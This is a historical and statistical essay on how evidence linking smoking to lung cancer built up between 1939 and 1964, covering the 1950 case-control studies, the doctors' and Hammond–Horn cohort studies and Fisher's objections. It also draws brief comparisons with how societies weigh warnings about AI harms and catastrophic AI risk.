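# From Tobacco Evidence to Tobacco Policy, and What the Delay Implies for AI Risk Warnings

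## Why delayed and uncertain harms are hard to act on

Smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease, emphysema and many other illnesses. Researchers published strong evidence of the link with lung cancer in 1950, but the United States didn't pass its first law on the matter until 1965, and that law required little more than a warning on the pack. People who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes cite this delay as an example of what happens when a society has the evidence and waits.

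| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1950 | Studies linking smoking to lung cancer |
| 1954 | US tobacco industry advertisement |
| 1957 | Official statements, Britain and US |
| 1962 | Royal College of Physicians report, Britain |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report, US |
| 1965 | US labelling law |
| 1971 | US ban on broadcast advertising |
| 1998 | Settlement between US states and tobacco companies |
| 2009 | US federal regulation of tobacco |

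Official ignorance explains only part of the delay between evidence and policy. Surgeon General Leroy Burney, the US government's chief public-health doctor, accepted in 1957 that smoking causes lung cancer, according to *Preventing Tobacco Related Cancers* (1997), a chapter in an oncology textbook. Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act eight years later, a year after the Surgeon General's 1964 report, according to The Pump Handle's *Public health classic: surgeon general's 1964 report on smoking and health* (2012). The average American adult smoked 3,522 cigarettes in 1950 and 4,345 in 1963.

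### Latency

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes. For smoking and lung cancer, it is several decades, and the lag is clear in national figures.

| Year | Cigarettes per US adult per year | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 US men |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 54 | – |
| 1925 | 1,085 | – |
| 1930 | 1,485 | 4.9 |
| 1950 | 3,522 | 22.2 |
| 1960 | 4,171 | 39.3 |
| 1970 | 3,985 | 55.9 |
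| 1980 | 3,851 | 73.3 |
| 1990 | 2,828 | 75.6 |

The cigarette counts and the death rates from 1950 to 1980 come from the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking Prevalence and Lung Cancer Death Rates*, part of a monograph from the early 1990s. The death rates for 1930 and 1990 come from *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), a review by the CDC, the US public-health agency. The two series seem consistent, since the Institute's rate for 1987, 74.9, is almost the same as the CDC's rate for 1990. The Institute adjusted its rates for age, so an ageing population does not explain the rise.

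Consumption peaked in 1963 and had fallen by about a third by 1990. Male deaths from lung cancer went on rising that whole time.

The lag is clearer among men born between 1901 and 1910 than in the average. In 1925, when they were about 15 to 24 years old, two in five of them smoked, and by 1940 more than three in five did. Their death rate from lung cancer was only 17 per 100,000 in 1950, but it reached 91 in 1960, 260 in 1970 and 543 in 1985. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because cancer becomes more common with age in smokers and nonsmokers alike. But men born later had higher death rates at the same age. At 40 to 49, the rate was 17 for this group, 24 for men born in the next decade and 35 for men born in the decade after that. It fell slightly only with men born in the 1930s, who smoked less.

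To an observer in 1925, the United States would have seemed to be getting healthier as it took up cigarettes. Cigarette consumption had risen twentyfold in 25 years, to about three a day per adult. Over the same years, the death rate from all causes fell from 2,518 to 2,069 per 100,000, and the rate for tuberculosis, the major lung disease of the time, fell from 206 to 93, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Age-Adjusted Death Rates for Selected Causes by Race and Sex*. The comparison is rough because the death rates cover only the states that registered deaths, and more states joined over time.

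A suspicious observer could have worried that deaths from cancer of all kinds had risen from 115 to 174 per 100,000, and deaths from heart disease from 265 to 434. But cancer killed women at a higher rate than men (191 against 159), and few women smoked. Among women born between 1901 and 1910, about 6 percent smoked in 1925. Better diagnosis was also a sensible explanation for a rise in recorded cancer, and in Britain it remained the first explanation even after the numbers had become alarming. According to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the 1962 British report, lung cancer among British men over 45 increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945, and people first suspected improved diagnosis and record-keeping.

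Lung cancer was rare in the 1920s. In 1919 a professor at a St. Louis hospital called in the senior medical students to watch an autopsy on a lung cancer patient, because most of them, he said, would never see another. One of the students, Alton Ochsner, who later became a well-known surgeon, didn't see a second case until 1936. He then saw nine in six months, all of them men who had smoked heavily since the First World War. The story is in American Heritage's *Cigarette Century*, a magazine history written around 1992. A warning about cigarettes in 1925 would have been right, but nobody could have proved it, because most of the deaths that would have been the evidence were still decades away.

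Latency also makes early estimates too low. The epidemiologist Prabhat Jha points out in *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020) that researchers could not reliably document the full effect of lifelong smoking in men until 2005, when they used data on British doctors born between 1900 and 1930. Earlier studies measured people who had not yet smoked for long enough. Jha cites a study of a million American adults, under way by 1959, that found a much higher risk of lung cancer in men who smoked but not in women who smoked, most of whom had not started in their early teens. The tobacco industry then used the missing result in women to argue that smoking was not the cause of lung cancer.

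The benefits of action also come late. The male death rate from lung cancer fell by 58 percent between 1990 and 2020, according to the American Cancer Society's *Smoking and lung cancer mortality rate trends in men and women*, but the decline began more than 25 years after consumption peaked. A politician who had taxed cigarettes heavily in 1955 would have faced angry smokers and tobacco growers within weeks, and could have shown few lives saved from lung cancer before retiring. Some benefits would have come sooner, since heart and vascular disease have a shorter latency, as Jha notes. Even so, the drawbacks of acting were immediate and easy to see, while most of the benefit came much later, to people who would never know they had received it.

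### How researchers measure a hidden risk

People often confuse relative risk with absolute risk. Relative risk is how many times more likely a harm is among exposed people than among unexposed people. Absolute risk is the probability that an exposed person suffers the harm.

In a 1959 article, Burney reported annual lung cancer death rates of 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and 127.2 per 100,000 among cigarette smokers. The relative risk of about 10 sounds terrifying, but the absolute risk was only about 1 in 790 a year. A smoker in the 1950s could know dozens of other smokers, watch them for years and see none of them get lung cancer. At the yearly rate Burney reported, nearly 4 in every 100 smokers would die of lung cancer over thirty years. The true rate climbs with age, so the lifetime risk is worse than the yearly figure suggests, but smokers don't experience their lifetime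 risk directly.

A high relative risk makes a cause easy to detect, but a government needs the absolute risk, multiplied by the number of people exposed, to know how many deaths are at stake. According to the *Summaries and Conclusions* of the 1964 Surgeon General's report, male cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, and of coronary artery disease at only 1.7 times the rate. Yet coronary disease accounted for 45 percent of the extra deaths among smokers and lung cancer for 16 percent, because coronary disease was much more common to begin with.

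Coronary disease was the larger harm, but it was harder to attribute to cigarettes. Of every 17 smokers who died of it, about 10 would have died of it at the non-smokers' rate, and no doctor could say which 10. The committee declared that smoking caused lung cancer in men. It considered a causal role in coronary disease unproven, but judged it more prudent for public health to assume one than to wait until no uncertainty remained. In the same chapter, the committee thus applied one standard of proof to the scientific verdict and a looser one to deciding what to do.

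A relative risk of 10 does not by itself show that smoking causes the harm. A confounder, a hidden factor that causes both the exposure and the harm, can make one look like the cause of the other. *Primary Pulmonary Malignancy* (Ochsner and DeBakey, 1939) listed war gas alongside influenza, motor exhaust and smoking among the proposed explanations for the rise in lung cancer. War service could have been such a confounder, since the army in France gave soldiers free cigarettes and the trenches exposed some of them to gas.

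Researchers had two main ways of testing the link between smoking and lung cancer in human populations. One was the case-control study, which compares the past exposure of people who have a disease with that of similar people who do not. It is quick and cheap because the patients are already ill, and the 1950 studies were of this type. But it relies on memory, and a patient with lung cancer may try harder to recall past smoking than a healthy person does.

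A cohort study records people's exposure first and then counts who falls ill or dies. This avoids errors of memory, but researchers must recruit many people and wait for some of them to die. The 1964 committee drew on seven such studies, in which 1,123,000 men had described their smoking habits and 37,391 of them had since died.

### Warnings about AI

An AI risk warning is a public statement that an AI system causes serious harm now or may cause it in the future, which are quite different claims.

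One claim is that an AI product harms some fraction of the people who use it. Suppose a chatbot with millions of users makes a small share of them seriously unwell. There would be victims, and similar people who never used the chatbot, so someone with good records could compare them and calculate the relative and absolute risks. Researchers would argue about confounders, since a lonely person might be more likely both to talk to a chatbot for hours and to fall ill. But these arguments would be about measurement, and epidemiologists have methods for settling them.

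The other claim concerns catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass-casualty or irreversible harm through misuse or loss of human control. Such a catastrophe has not happened, so there are no deaths to count, and if it would harm everyone at once, there would be no unexposed group for comparison. Anyone estimating its probability has to rely on sources such as laboratory experiments, smaller incidents, theory and expert opinion.

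Smoking resembles the AI harms that can be counted, but even that match is imperfect. Lung cancer took decades to appear, whereas a chatbot might cause harm within weeks, which would make evidence much faster to gather. But AI companies replace their models often, so a careful cohort study might finish after everyone has stopped using the model it examined.

The usual complaint about tobacco is that governments and companies had counts of the people harmed and did not act on them. The same complaint applies to a chatbot that harms its users, once someone has counted the cases. It applies less easily to an AI catastrophe, because nobody has the equivalent of the 1950 smoking studies for an event that has not occurred. Asking for better evidence of that risk is not, by itself, doing what the cigarette companies did.

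People who warn of AI catastrophe can fairly reply, though, that asking for a death count made sense with cigarettes because lung cancer deaths came slowly and the early ones gave warning of the rest. With a catastrophe, the first case might be the one that policy needed to prevent. Governments therefore face an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act before the evidence is firm or wait until it may be too late. The nearest tobacco counterpart to someone warning of AI catastrophe is someone warning about cigarettes in 1925, with a worrying trend, a plausible mechanism and hardly any deaths to cite.

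Smoking turned out to explain far more of the rise in lung cancer than anything else on Ochsner and DeBakey's 1939 list, but we know this only because people died in large enough numbers to show it. An official who had acted on the whole list would have spent much of the effort on things that explained little of the rise. Some warnings that nobody can check by counting are true and others are false. The tobacco record contains only a warning that came true, which limits how much we can learn from it about catastrophe.

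Three possible causes of the delay after 1950 are latency, honest scientific disagreement, and funded doubt, meaning uncertainty that an interested party pays to create, enlarge or prolong. The delay must have ended because of a trigger, an event or change after which a government, court or company acted on evidence it already had. The dates from 1965 to 2009 suggest that there were several triggers. Which of these causes and triggers exist for AI may well differ between harms to users and catastrophe.

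People disagree about whether other technologies should be compared with tobacco at all. *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the British anti-smoking charity ASH, rejects attempts to rank social media against cigarettes as oversimplified, but accepts comparing how governments respond when evidence of harm conflicts with powerful commercial interests.

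## The studies that tied cigarettes to lung cancer, 1939 to 1957

Honest disagreement may explain some of the delay after 1950, but how much depends on how good the evidence was in each year. Researchers built up that evidence from several kinds of study with different weaknesses, and sceptics had better reasons for doubt in 1950 than in 1957.

### The German studies

In 1939 F. H. Müller compared 86 men in Germany who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of the same ages. Three of the patients and 14 of the healthy men were non-smokers, while 56 of the patients and 31 of the healthy men smoked heavily. A second German study, in 1943, also showed that most people with lung cancer smoked cigarettes. Jha writes that researchers in Germany noticed both studies, but that English-language authors rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war.

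The war is only part of the explanation. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) cited Müller on its first page, but said that neither this study nor a few others of similar size could be conclusive. Doll and Hill had a point, since in one of the others, a British inquiry, 8 of 82 lung cancer patients were non-smokers, against 11 in the comparison group, a difference that chance could easily produce.

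Many doctors also distrusted statistics as a way of finding causes. The British cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway had examined death records in the 1930s and pointed to cigarettes in work published in 1947. According to *Medicine and the Public*, his work carried little weight because few people then accepted a correlation as a legitimate explanation. But the rise in deaths worried the Medical Research Council (MRC), which funds medical research for the British government, enough that it held a conference on lung cancer in February 1947. The conference led Richard Doll, a doctor, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, to begin their study.

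### Two large case-control studies in 1950

Researchers published five case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer within nine months in 1950, according to *When truth is unwelcome*, a commentary by Thun, an epidemiologist at the American Cancer Society. The two largest were by Ernest Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and by Doll and Hill in Britain.

Wynder was a medical student with no training in statistics. He had watched the autopsy of a man with lung cancer, whose widow later told him that the man had smoked two packs a day. Graham, a well-known chest surgeon and a heavy smoker, doubted that the study was needed but let Wynder interview patients on the surgical wards. Of their 605 male patients with the main types of lung cancer, 1.3 percent were non-smokers, defined as averaging less than one cigarette a day over the past 20 years. Among male patients with other diseases,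 adjusted to the same ages, the figure was 14.6 percent. Of the lung cancer patients, 51.2 percent smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 19.1 percent of the others. In one part of the study, interviewers who did not know the diagnoses questioned 100 men with lung cancer and 186 with other chest diseases, and got similar results.

Doll and Hill, who also smoked, expected the cause of lung cancer to be tarred roads or car exhaust. Between April 1948 and October 1949, 20 London hospitals told them of patients admitted with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Four almoners (hospital social workers) interviewed the patients from a fixed list of questions. For each lung cancer patient, the almoner also interviewed a control patient without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group, in the same hospital at about the same time. This produced 709 pairs, 649 of men and 60 of women.

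The BMJ study counted anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. An editorial in the same journal, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), called deciding where to draw this line an obvious preliminary difficulty. The definition mattered because nearly every British man had smoked at some time, so the comparison depended on the few who had not.

| Men interviewed by Doll and Hill | Non-smokers | Smokers | Total |
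|---|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 2 | 647 | 649 |
| With diseases other than cancer | 27 | 622 | 649 |

Smokers made up 99.7 percent of the lung cancer patients and 95.8 percent of the controls. These percentages are close, but there were 323.5 smokers for every non-smoker among the patients (647 ÷ 2) and only 23 among the controls (622 ÷ 27). Dividing 323.5 by 23 gives an odds ratio of 14.

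This odds ratio is close to the relative risk, although the study did not measure anyone's risk. Suppose a population has S smokers, of whom *a* get lung cancer, and N non-smokers, of whom *b* get it. The relative risk is (*a*/S) ÷ (*b*/N), which equals (*a*/*b*) ÷ (S/N). The ratio of smokers to non-smokers among the patients estimates *a*/*b*. The same ratio among the controls, who did not have the disease, estimates (S − *a*)/(N − *b*). When the disease is rare, *a* and *b* are very small compared with S and N, so this is almost exactly S/N. At Burney's death rates for American smokers and non-smokers, the relative risk is 9.94 and the odds ratio is 9.95.

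The method still assumes that the controls smoked about as much as the population the patients came from. Hospital patients may have smoked more, since smoking causes other illnesses too, which would make 14 an underestimate. The larger problem is that only two of the lung cancer patients were non-smokers. If there had been four, the odds ratio would have been 7. By the usual approximate formula, the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 3 to 59. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a million, but nobody could say precisely how large the effect was.

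Thun also gives a relative risk of 14 for the British study, but nearly 7 for the American one. The percentages of non-smokers quoted above for Wynder and Graham yield about 13, so Thun's lower figure presumably comes from a different comparison. Either figure is a large relative risk.

### How Doll and Hill tested their own result

The interviewers usually knew which patients were thought to have lung cancer. Doll and Hill had hoped to hide the site of the cancer from them, but managed it for only 61 of 1,732 cancer patients. An interviewer who suspected cigarettes might have questioned the lung cancer patients more closely about smoking or rounded up the amounts they reported.

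Hospital errors let Doll and Hill check whether the interviewers had inflated the answers of lung cancer patients. The interviewers had questioned 209 patients whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. If they had been inflating the answers, these patients would have looked like heavy smokers too, but they did not. Among them, 35 were non-smokers and 16 smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. Doll and Hill calculated that the figures would have been 37 and 21 if these patients had smoked like the other patients without lung cancer, allowing for age and sex. Of the 709 patients who did have lung cancer, only 21 were non-smokers and 174 smoked 25 or more a day.

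Patients who blamed smoking for their chest illness might also have exaggerated how much they smoked. But patients with other respiratory diseases, who had the same reason to exaggerate, gave smoking histories much like those of the other patients without lung cancer. To check how well patients remembered their smoking, the almoners interviewed 50 of the controls again at least six months later. Individual answers changed, but not enough to hide the broad differences between the groups.

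Doll and Hill matched patients and controls by age, but not by where they lived. More of the lung cancer patients came from outside London, because people travelled to the city's specialist centres for treatment. People in small towns and the countryside smoked less than Londoners, so this difference would, if anything, have weakened the link between smoking and lung cancer. Doll and Hill also repeated the comparison using only the 98 pairs from district hospitals, all of whom lived in Greater London. In this group, two lung cancer patients and nine controls were non-smokers, while 21 lung cancer patients and 11 controls smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day.

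Among the smokers Doll and Hill interviewed, lung cancer patients were less likely than controls to say that they inhaled (61.6 percent against 67.2 percent), although inhaling should increase the risk if smoke causes lung cancer. The difference vanished when they compared the patients with everyone else they had interviewed, adjusting for age and sex, but there was still no sign that inhaling did any harm. They reported the anomaly and did not explain it away.

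Doll and Hill wrote that an association between smoking and lung cancer did not necessarily mean that smoking caused the disease. Lung cancer could not have caused the smoking, since the patients had begun to smoke before they had symptoms. Doll and Hill also could not think of any common cause that would lead people to take up smoking and then give them cancer 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer.

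A careful reader in 1950 could have concluded that the link was real, that it grew stronger with the amount smoked, and that cause and effect was the likeliest explanation. That reader would also have had good reasons to want more evidence. Researchers argued that they could not think of a common cause of smoking and lung cancer, which is a weaker argument than a test that rules one out. The only cancer-causing substance anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which Doll and Hill thought might come from insecticide. The case-control design was also unfamiliar. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* had hesitated over a smaller case-control study by Morton Levin and colleagues, and published it only after the much larger paper by Wynder and Graham arrived.

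Some of the resistance came from how common smoking was, more than from doubts about method. Thun notes that most doctors and scientists smoked, and Doll later said that the habit was so common that people were less able to see it as a major threat. The findings persuaded Graham to quit smoking in 1951, but it was too late, and he died of lung cancer in 1957.

### Following men who were still alive

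The next step was to ask people about their smoking before they fell ill. In October 1951 Doll and Hill posted a short questionnaire to 59,600 British doctors, according to *The British Doctors’ Study (1951–2001)*, an account of the project. They chose doctors because the medical register made them easy to trace and because they expected doctors to describe their habits accurately. They received 41,024 replies, 34,866 of them from men. Nearly a third of the doctors did not answer, which could have distorted the overall death rate. But this could have created a false link between smoking and lung cancer only if whether doctors answered had depended on both their smoking and their future chance of lung cancer.

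The first report appeared in June 1954 and the second in 1956. Burney summarised the results after four and a half years, when 1,714 of the male doctors aged 35 and over had died, 84 of them of lung cancer. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers, who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. The heavy smokers' rate was therefore about 24 times that of non-smokers. A steady rise like this, called a dose-response relationship, is what one would expect if smoking caused lung cancer. A confounder could produce the same pattern only if it also increased step by step with the number of cigarettes.

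The American study was much larger. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society enlisted 22,000 volunteers in January 1952 (Mendes, *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*). The volunteers recruited 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 in ten states and recorded their smoking habits. Each volunteer kept track of five to ten men and reported whether each was alive, dead or untraceable. Hammond and Horn obtained death certificates for the men who died.

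Hammond had expected to follow the men for at least three years before he could estimate the effect accurately. But the difference between smokers and non-smokers was so large that he and Horn published after about 20 months, in August 1954. In their opinion, regular cigarette smoking was a cause of deaths from both lung cancer and coronary disease. Both had smoked cigarettes heavily and had switched to pipes. In their later data, men who smoked only pipes died of lung cancer at three times the rate of men who had never smoked, still far below the rate for cigarette smokers.

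When the study ended after 44 months, 11,870 of the men had died. Hammond and Horn had the lung cancer diagnoses checked, in most cases by microscope, and calculated separate rates for the well-established cases. They left out adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer that seemed less closely linked to smoking.

| Cigarettes smoked per day | Well-established lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year |
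|---|---|
| Never smoked | 3.4 |
| Less than half a pack | 51.4 |
| Half a pack to one pack | 59.3 |
| One to two packs | 143.9 |
| More than two packs | 217.3 |

The highest rate is 64 times the lowest, but the exact ratio is uncertain because only four men who had never smoked died of a well-established case. The increase in the rate from row to row is much harder to dismiss.

Men who had stopped smoking at least ten years earlier also had much lower rates than men who still smoked. Among those who had smoked a pack or more a day, the rate was 60.5 for former smokers and about 157 for current smokers. Men who quit may have differed from men who didn't, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, but it is what we would expect if smoking caused lung cancer. Hammond (1958) also reported an extremely strong association between cigarettes and lung cancer in rural areas as well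 as in large cities, which is evidence against the theory that city air was to blame.

The study also estimated the total number of extra deaths among regular cigarette smokers, which a case-control study of lung cancer could not have done. Of the 7,316 who died, about 2,665 would not have died in that period if smokers had died at the non-smokers' rates. As in the 1964 figures, coronary disease accounted for far more of the extra deaths (52.1 percent) than lung cancer (13.5 percent).

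By the end of 1954, two research teams in different countries had asked men about their smoking before any diagnosis of lung cancer, and had found the same link as the interviews of 1950. A careful reader could therefore set aside the worry that cancer patients had misremembered their smoking or that interviewers had prompted them. Something else might still have caused both smoking and lung cancer, because nobody had assigned people at random to smoke. But it would have had to be strong enough to multiply the risk of lung cancer many times, and to explain why the risk rose with each extra pack.

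The doctors' study went on until 2001. It found that lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life, and that stopping at 60 gains back about three of those years, at 50 about six, at 40 about nine, and at 30 about ten (Cancer Research UK, *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life*, 2004).

### Painting tar on mice

Statistics from human populations could not show what in the smoke did the damage. In 1953 Wynder, Graham and their colleague Adele Croninger published an experiment that tried to find out. They collected tar from a machine Graham had designed to smoke cigarettes roughly as people do, and painted it on the skin of mice. After an average of 71 weeks, about half of the mice had growths, including cancers confirmed under the microscope.

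The experiment showed that cigarette tar can cause cancer in living tissue. It also answered the criticism that researchers in earlier animal work had burned tobacco at temperatures unlike those in a real cigarette. The 71-week wait, a large part of a mouse's life, helped to explain why shorter experiments had found so little.

Painting concentrated tar on mouse skin could not show that smoke causes cancer in a human lung, because skin differs from lung tissue and painting on tar differs from breathing smoke. Clarence Little, speaking for the tobacco industry's research committee, correctly pointed out that animals made to inhale smoke had not, at the time, developed the most common type of human lung cancer. Mouse skin was also a poor guide to which pollutant mattered most. Coal products were more potent than tobacco tar in such tests, which was one reason Doll and Hill had at first doubted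 that cigarettes were an important cause.

So the mouse experiments would have proved little alone, but they answered the complaint that the link was merely statistical by showing that cigarettes contained a substance that could cause cancer. In 1955 a researcher named Cooper found that cigarette smoke contained benzpyrene, one of the chemicals thought to have caused cancer in chimney sweeps. Even so, Burney conceded in 1959 that nobody had traced the whole process from smoke to tumour in a human being.

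### The official statements of 1957

Three expert judgements came out in 1957. In one, a US study group set up by two government research institutes and two medical charities said the evidence established "beyond reasonable doubt" that cigarettes were a cause of the rapid rise in epidermoid carcinoma, then the main type of lung cancer linked to smoking.

In Britain the Medical Research Council concluded that a major part of the increase in lung cancer was associated with smoking, and that the most reasonable interpretation was "one of direct cause and effect". It attributed a small number of cases to industrial hazards and said air pollution might explain a proportion that nobody could yet measure. A junior health minister reported the Council's advice to the House of Commons on 27 June 1957 (Hansard, 1957).

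On 12 July, Burney stated for the US Public Health Service that the weight of the evidence increasingly pointed towards excessive smoking as "one of the causative factors in lung cancer". ABA Journal's *July 12 1957 Surgeon General links smoking and lung cancer* describes the statement as a single, circumspect page. In *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957), a U.S. News & World Report interview about the statement, a government health official would not agree that the Service had pinpointed smoking as the cause.

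Part of this caution was justified, because smoking is not the only cause of lung cancer and "one of the causative factors" is accurate. "Excessive" is harder to defend, because in the British figures published the year before, even light smokers died of lung cancer at nearly seven times the rate of non-smokers. A moderate smoker could reasonably but wrongly have concluded from Burney's statement that they were safe.

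### When did doubt stop being reasonable?

Writers disagree about when the evidence became strong enough to act on. Thun argues that the 1950 studies should have prompted a much stronger and faster response, because a relative risk of 14 is too high to dismiss as bias. He concedes that researchers then had no established method for calculating and interpreting odds ratios. But Doll and Hill did publish rough relative risks in 1950, which they calculated another way and described as speculative. They put the risk of someone who smoked about 20 cigarettes a day at 26 times that of a non-smoker. Readers who trusted the assumptions behind these estimates could see how strong the link was.

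Mendes, writing for the American Cancer Society, says that the 1950 studies were not convincing enough because they relied on patients' own accounts, and that it took the cohort studies of 1954 to make a convincing case. Historians of British policy tend to stress how unsettled things looked at the time. *Post war smoking policy in the UK* heads its section on the 1950s "scientific and policy uncertainty".

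These dates differ partly because different decisions required different evidence. A smoker deciding whether to quit had reason enough in 1950, because quitting was worthwhile even if the link was only probably causal. A government also needed to know the number of deaths, which only the cohort studies could supply. A scientist who wanted every alternative explanation ruled out could remain unconvinced for longer still, as the statistician Ronald Fisher did. He argued that genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

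The delay in policy is probably best measured from 1957. Scientific uncertainty is a fair explanation for inaction in 1951 and a weaker one in 1955. By the end of the summer of 1957, the British and American governments had both received expert advice that cigarettes were a cause of lung cancer, but the first American law came eight years later.

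## The objections: healthy old smokers and hidden causes

Many people remained unconvinced by the expert statements of 1957, including many with no financial reason to doubt them. Smokers thought about the smokers they knew, most of whom seemed healthy. Some statisticians pointed out that a correlation can have more than one explanation. Both objections are partly true.

### The smoker who lives to ninety

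Many people can name a heavy smoker who lived to ninety, or a non-smoker who died of lung cancer. In 1991 the researchers Charlie Davison, George Davey Smith and Stephen Frankel used the term "lay epidemiology" for judging risk from such cases. They had studied how people in south Wales talked about heart disease. People noted who fell ill among relatives, neighbours and public figures, and formed a picture of the sort of person who has a heart attack. They also remembered exceptions, such as the fat smoker who survives into old age and the fit man who drops dead, and trusted health campaigns less because the campaigns ignored such cases.

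Nobody knows enough smokers to learn much about lung cancer by tallying which of them fell ill, although the method is sensible and epidemiologists do much the same thing.

Law (1990), in *Genetic predisposition to lung cancer*, put the lifetime risk of lung cancer at about 15 percent for British men who smoke 20 or more cigarettes a day. Each such man therefore has an 85 percent chance of avoiding it. If you know five of them and their fates are independent, the chance that none gets lung cancer is 0.85 to the fifth power, or about 44 percent. With ten smokers the chance is 20 percent, and with twenty it is 4 percent. Almost half the people who know five lifelong heavy smokers will therefore never see one of them get lung cancer, even though the risk is far higher than most risks we worry about.

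Five smokers without lung cancer are still some evidence that smoking is safe. Suppose the lifetime risk for a non-smoker is 1.5 percent, a tenth of the smoker's. If cigarettes were harmless, the probability that all five men avoided lung cancer would be 0.985 to the fifth power, or about 93 percent, which is about twice the 44 percent probability at the smoker's risk. Someone who began 90 percent sure that smoking causes lung cancer should therefore end up about 81 percent sure. Hammond and Horn's cohort study should count as much stronger evidence.

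The calculation also assumes that you follow the five men until they die. In practice, people judge from friends of their own age, and because the risk comes late, a 38-year-old learns almost nothing from his smoking friends about their chances at 58. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, described the conventional model, in which the incidence of lung cancer rises as the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. A man who started at 18 has smoked for 20 years at 38 and for 40 years at 58, so on this model his yearly risk is 16 or 32 times as high at 58.

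Some smokers escape lung cancer only because something else kills them first. If a smoker dies of a heart attack at 55, his friends count him as a smoker who never got lung cancer, although smoking may well have killed him. People also talk less about smokers who have died, while a ninety-year-old smoker is still around to tell them about his habit.

Non-smokers with lung cancer are easier to explain. They would refute the claim that only smoking causes lung cancer, but the Medical Research Council had not claimed that in 1957. Non-smokers in the cohort studies had a low death rate from lung cancer, and a low rate among millions of people still produces many cases, which the patients' friends remember.

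Doctors had a more respectable reason to be troubled by exceptions, because their model of a cause came from infectious disease. Koch's postulates, a set of nineteenth-century rules, required a researcher to isolate a parasite and produce the disease with it in the laboratory. Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta note in *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (2006) that these rules had limited use for chronic diseases with environmental causes. Decades later, Richard Doll listed the authority of the postulates among the reasons doctors resisted his findings.

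A bacterium can cause a disease without making everyone who carries it ill. According to *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship*, a large proportion of South Koreans carry the tuberculosis bacterium but very few have the disease, and nobody concludes from this that the bacterium is harmless. Tobacco companies nevertheless used the fact that most lifelong smokers don't get lung cancer as an argument in court.

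### Fisher and the hidden gene

Ronald Fisher was a much more formidable critic. He was a geneticist who had done more than almost anyone to create modern statistics, and he had worked out how to design experiments that separate causes from coincidences.

His starting point was sound. Fisher (1958) explained in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that an association between A and B may arise because A causes B, because B causes A, or because something else causes both. He gave the example of Britain's apple imports, which had been high in years when divorces were high, though nobody thought the imports were the cause. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning A at random. If a coin toss decides who smokes, neither genes nor illness can influence the choice.

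Fisher accepted that nobody could run an experiment that forbade a thousand teenagers to smoke and forced another thousand to smoke at least 30 cigarettes a day. He didn't blame Doll, Hill or Hammond for not running such a trial, but he thought that without one they had to work much harder to exclude other explanations. He had read that 19 investigations agreed with Hill, and he objected that they repeated the same kind of evidence. Repeating a study reduces the error due to chance but not an error built into the method.

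Fisher's preferred alternative was that a person's genes might influence both the taste for cigarettes and the chance of cancer. To test whether genes influence smoking, he compared identical twins, who share all their genes, with non-identical twins. His pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprinted his letters on two sets of twin data, one on men in Germany and the other, from the London psychiatrist Eliot Slater, on women.

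| Twins | Pairs | Pairs with clearly different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, non-identical | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Slater's women, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Slater's women, non-identical | 18 | 9 (50%) |

A columnist in *New Scientist* objected that identical twins may copy each other. Fisher had a good answer, because 27 of Slater's identical pairs had been separated at or soon after birth. Only four of those pairs differed in their smoking, compared with five of the 26 pairs who grew up together. The samples are small, but they are decent evidence that genes influence whether people smoke.

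The second half of the idea had much less support. Fisher pointed out that strains of mice differ in the cancers they get, and that people with blood group A are more prone to stomach cancer. He inferred that groups of smokers with different genes would probably differ in their cancer rates. This is plausible, but he had no data showing that the genes that encourage smoking also cause lung cancer, or that they raise the risk by anything close to the increase found in the cohort studies.

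### The puzzle about inhaling

The most awkward evidence Fisher raised against Doll and Hill was an anomaly in their own data on inhaling. He obtained the original counts and compared men who smoked similar amounts. He calculated that if inhaling made no difference, about 445 of the male smokers with lung cancer would have been inhalers. Only 399 were, a shortfall of about 10 percent that would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. He wrote that anyone who argued from association to causation should also recommend inhaling as a way to prevent cancer.

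His joke raised a fair challenge. He also complained, reasonably, that Doll and Hill had not asked about inhaling in their questionnaire to British doctors, who would have understood the term.

But his tables used only the matched controls, and the difference had disappeared in Doll and Hill's wider comparison. The result also depended on patients' own accounts of how they smoked. By 1964 the Surgeon General's committee had more studies, and in almost every one with adequate data, the risk of lung cancer rose with inhalation, as well as with the number of cigarettes and the years of smoking. Fisher, who died in 1962, had said in his lecture that a strong link between inhaling and lung cancer would fit the theory that smoke causes the disease.

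### Where the gene theory failed

Fisher also suggested that cancer might cause smoking. Early changes in the lung might produce a slight irritation, which people would relieve with a cigarette. For this to be true, the irritation would have to begin in the teens or twenties, several decades before the cancer, and it would have to have become far more common just when cigarettes became cheap and popular.

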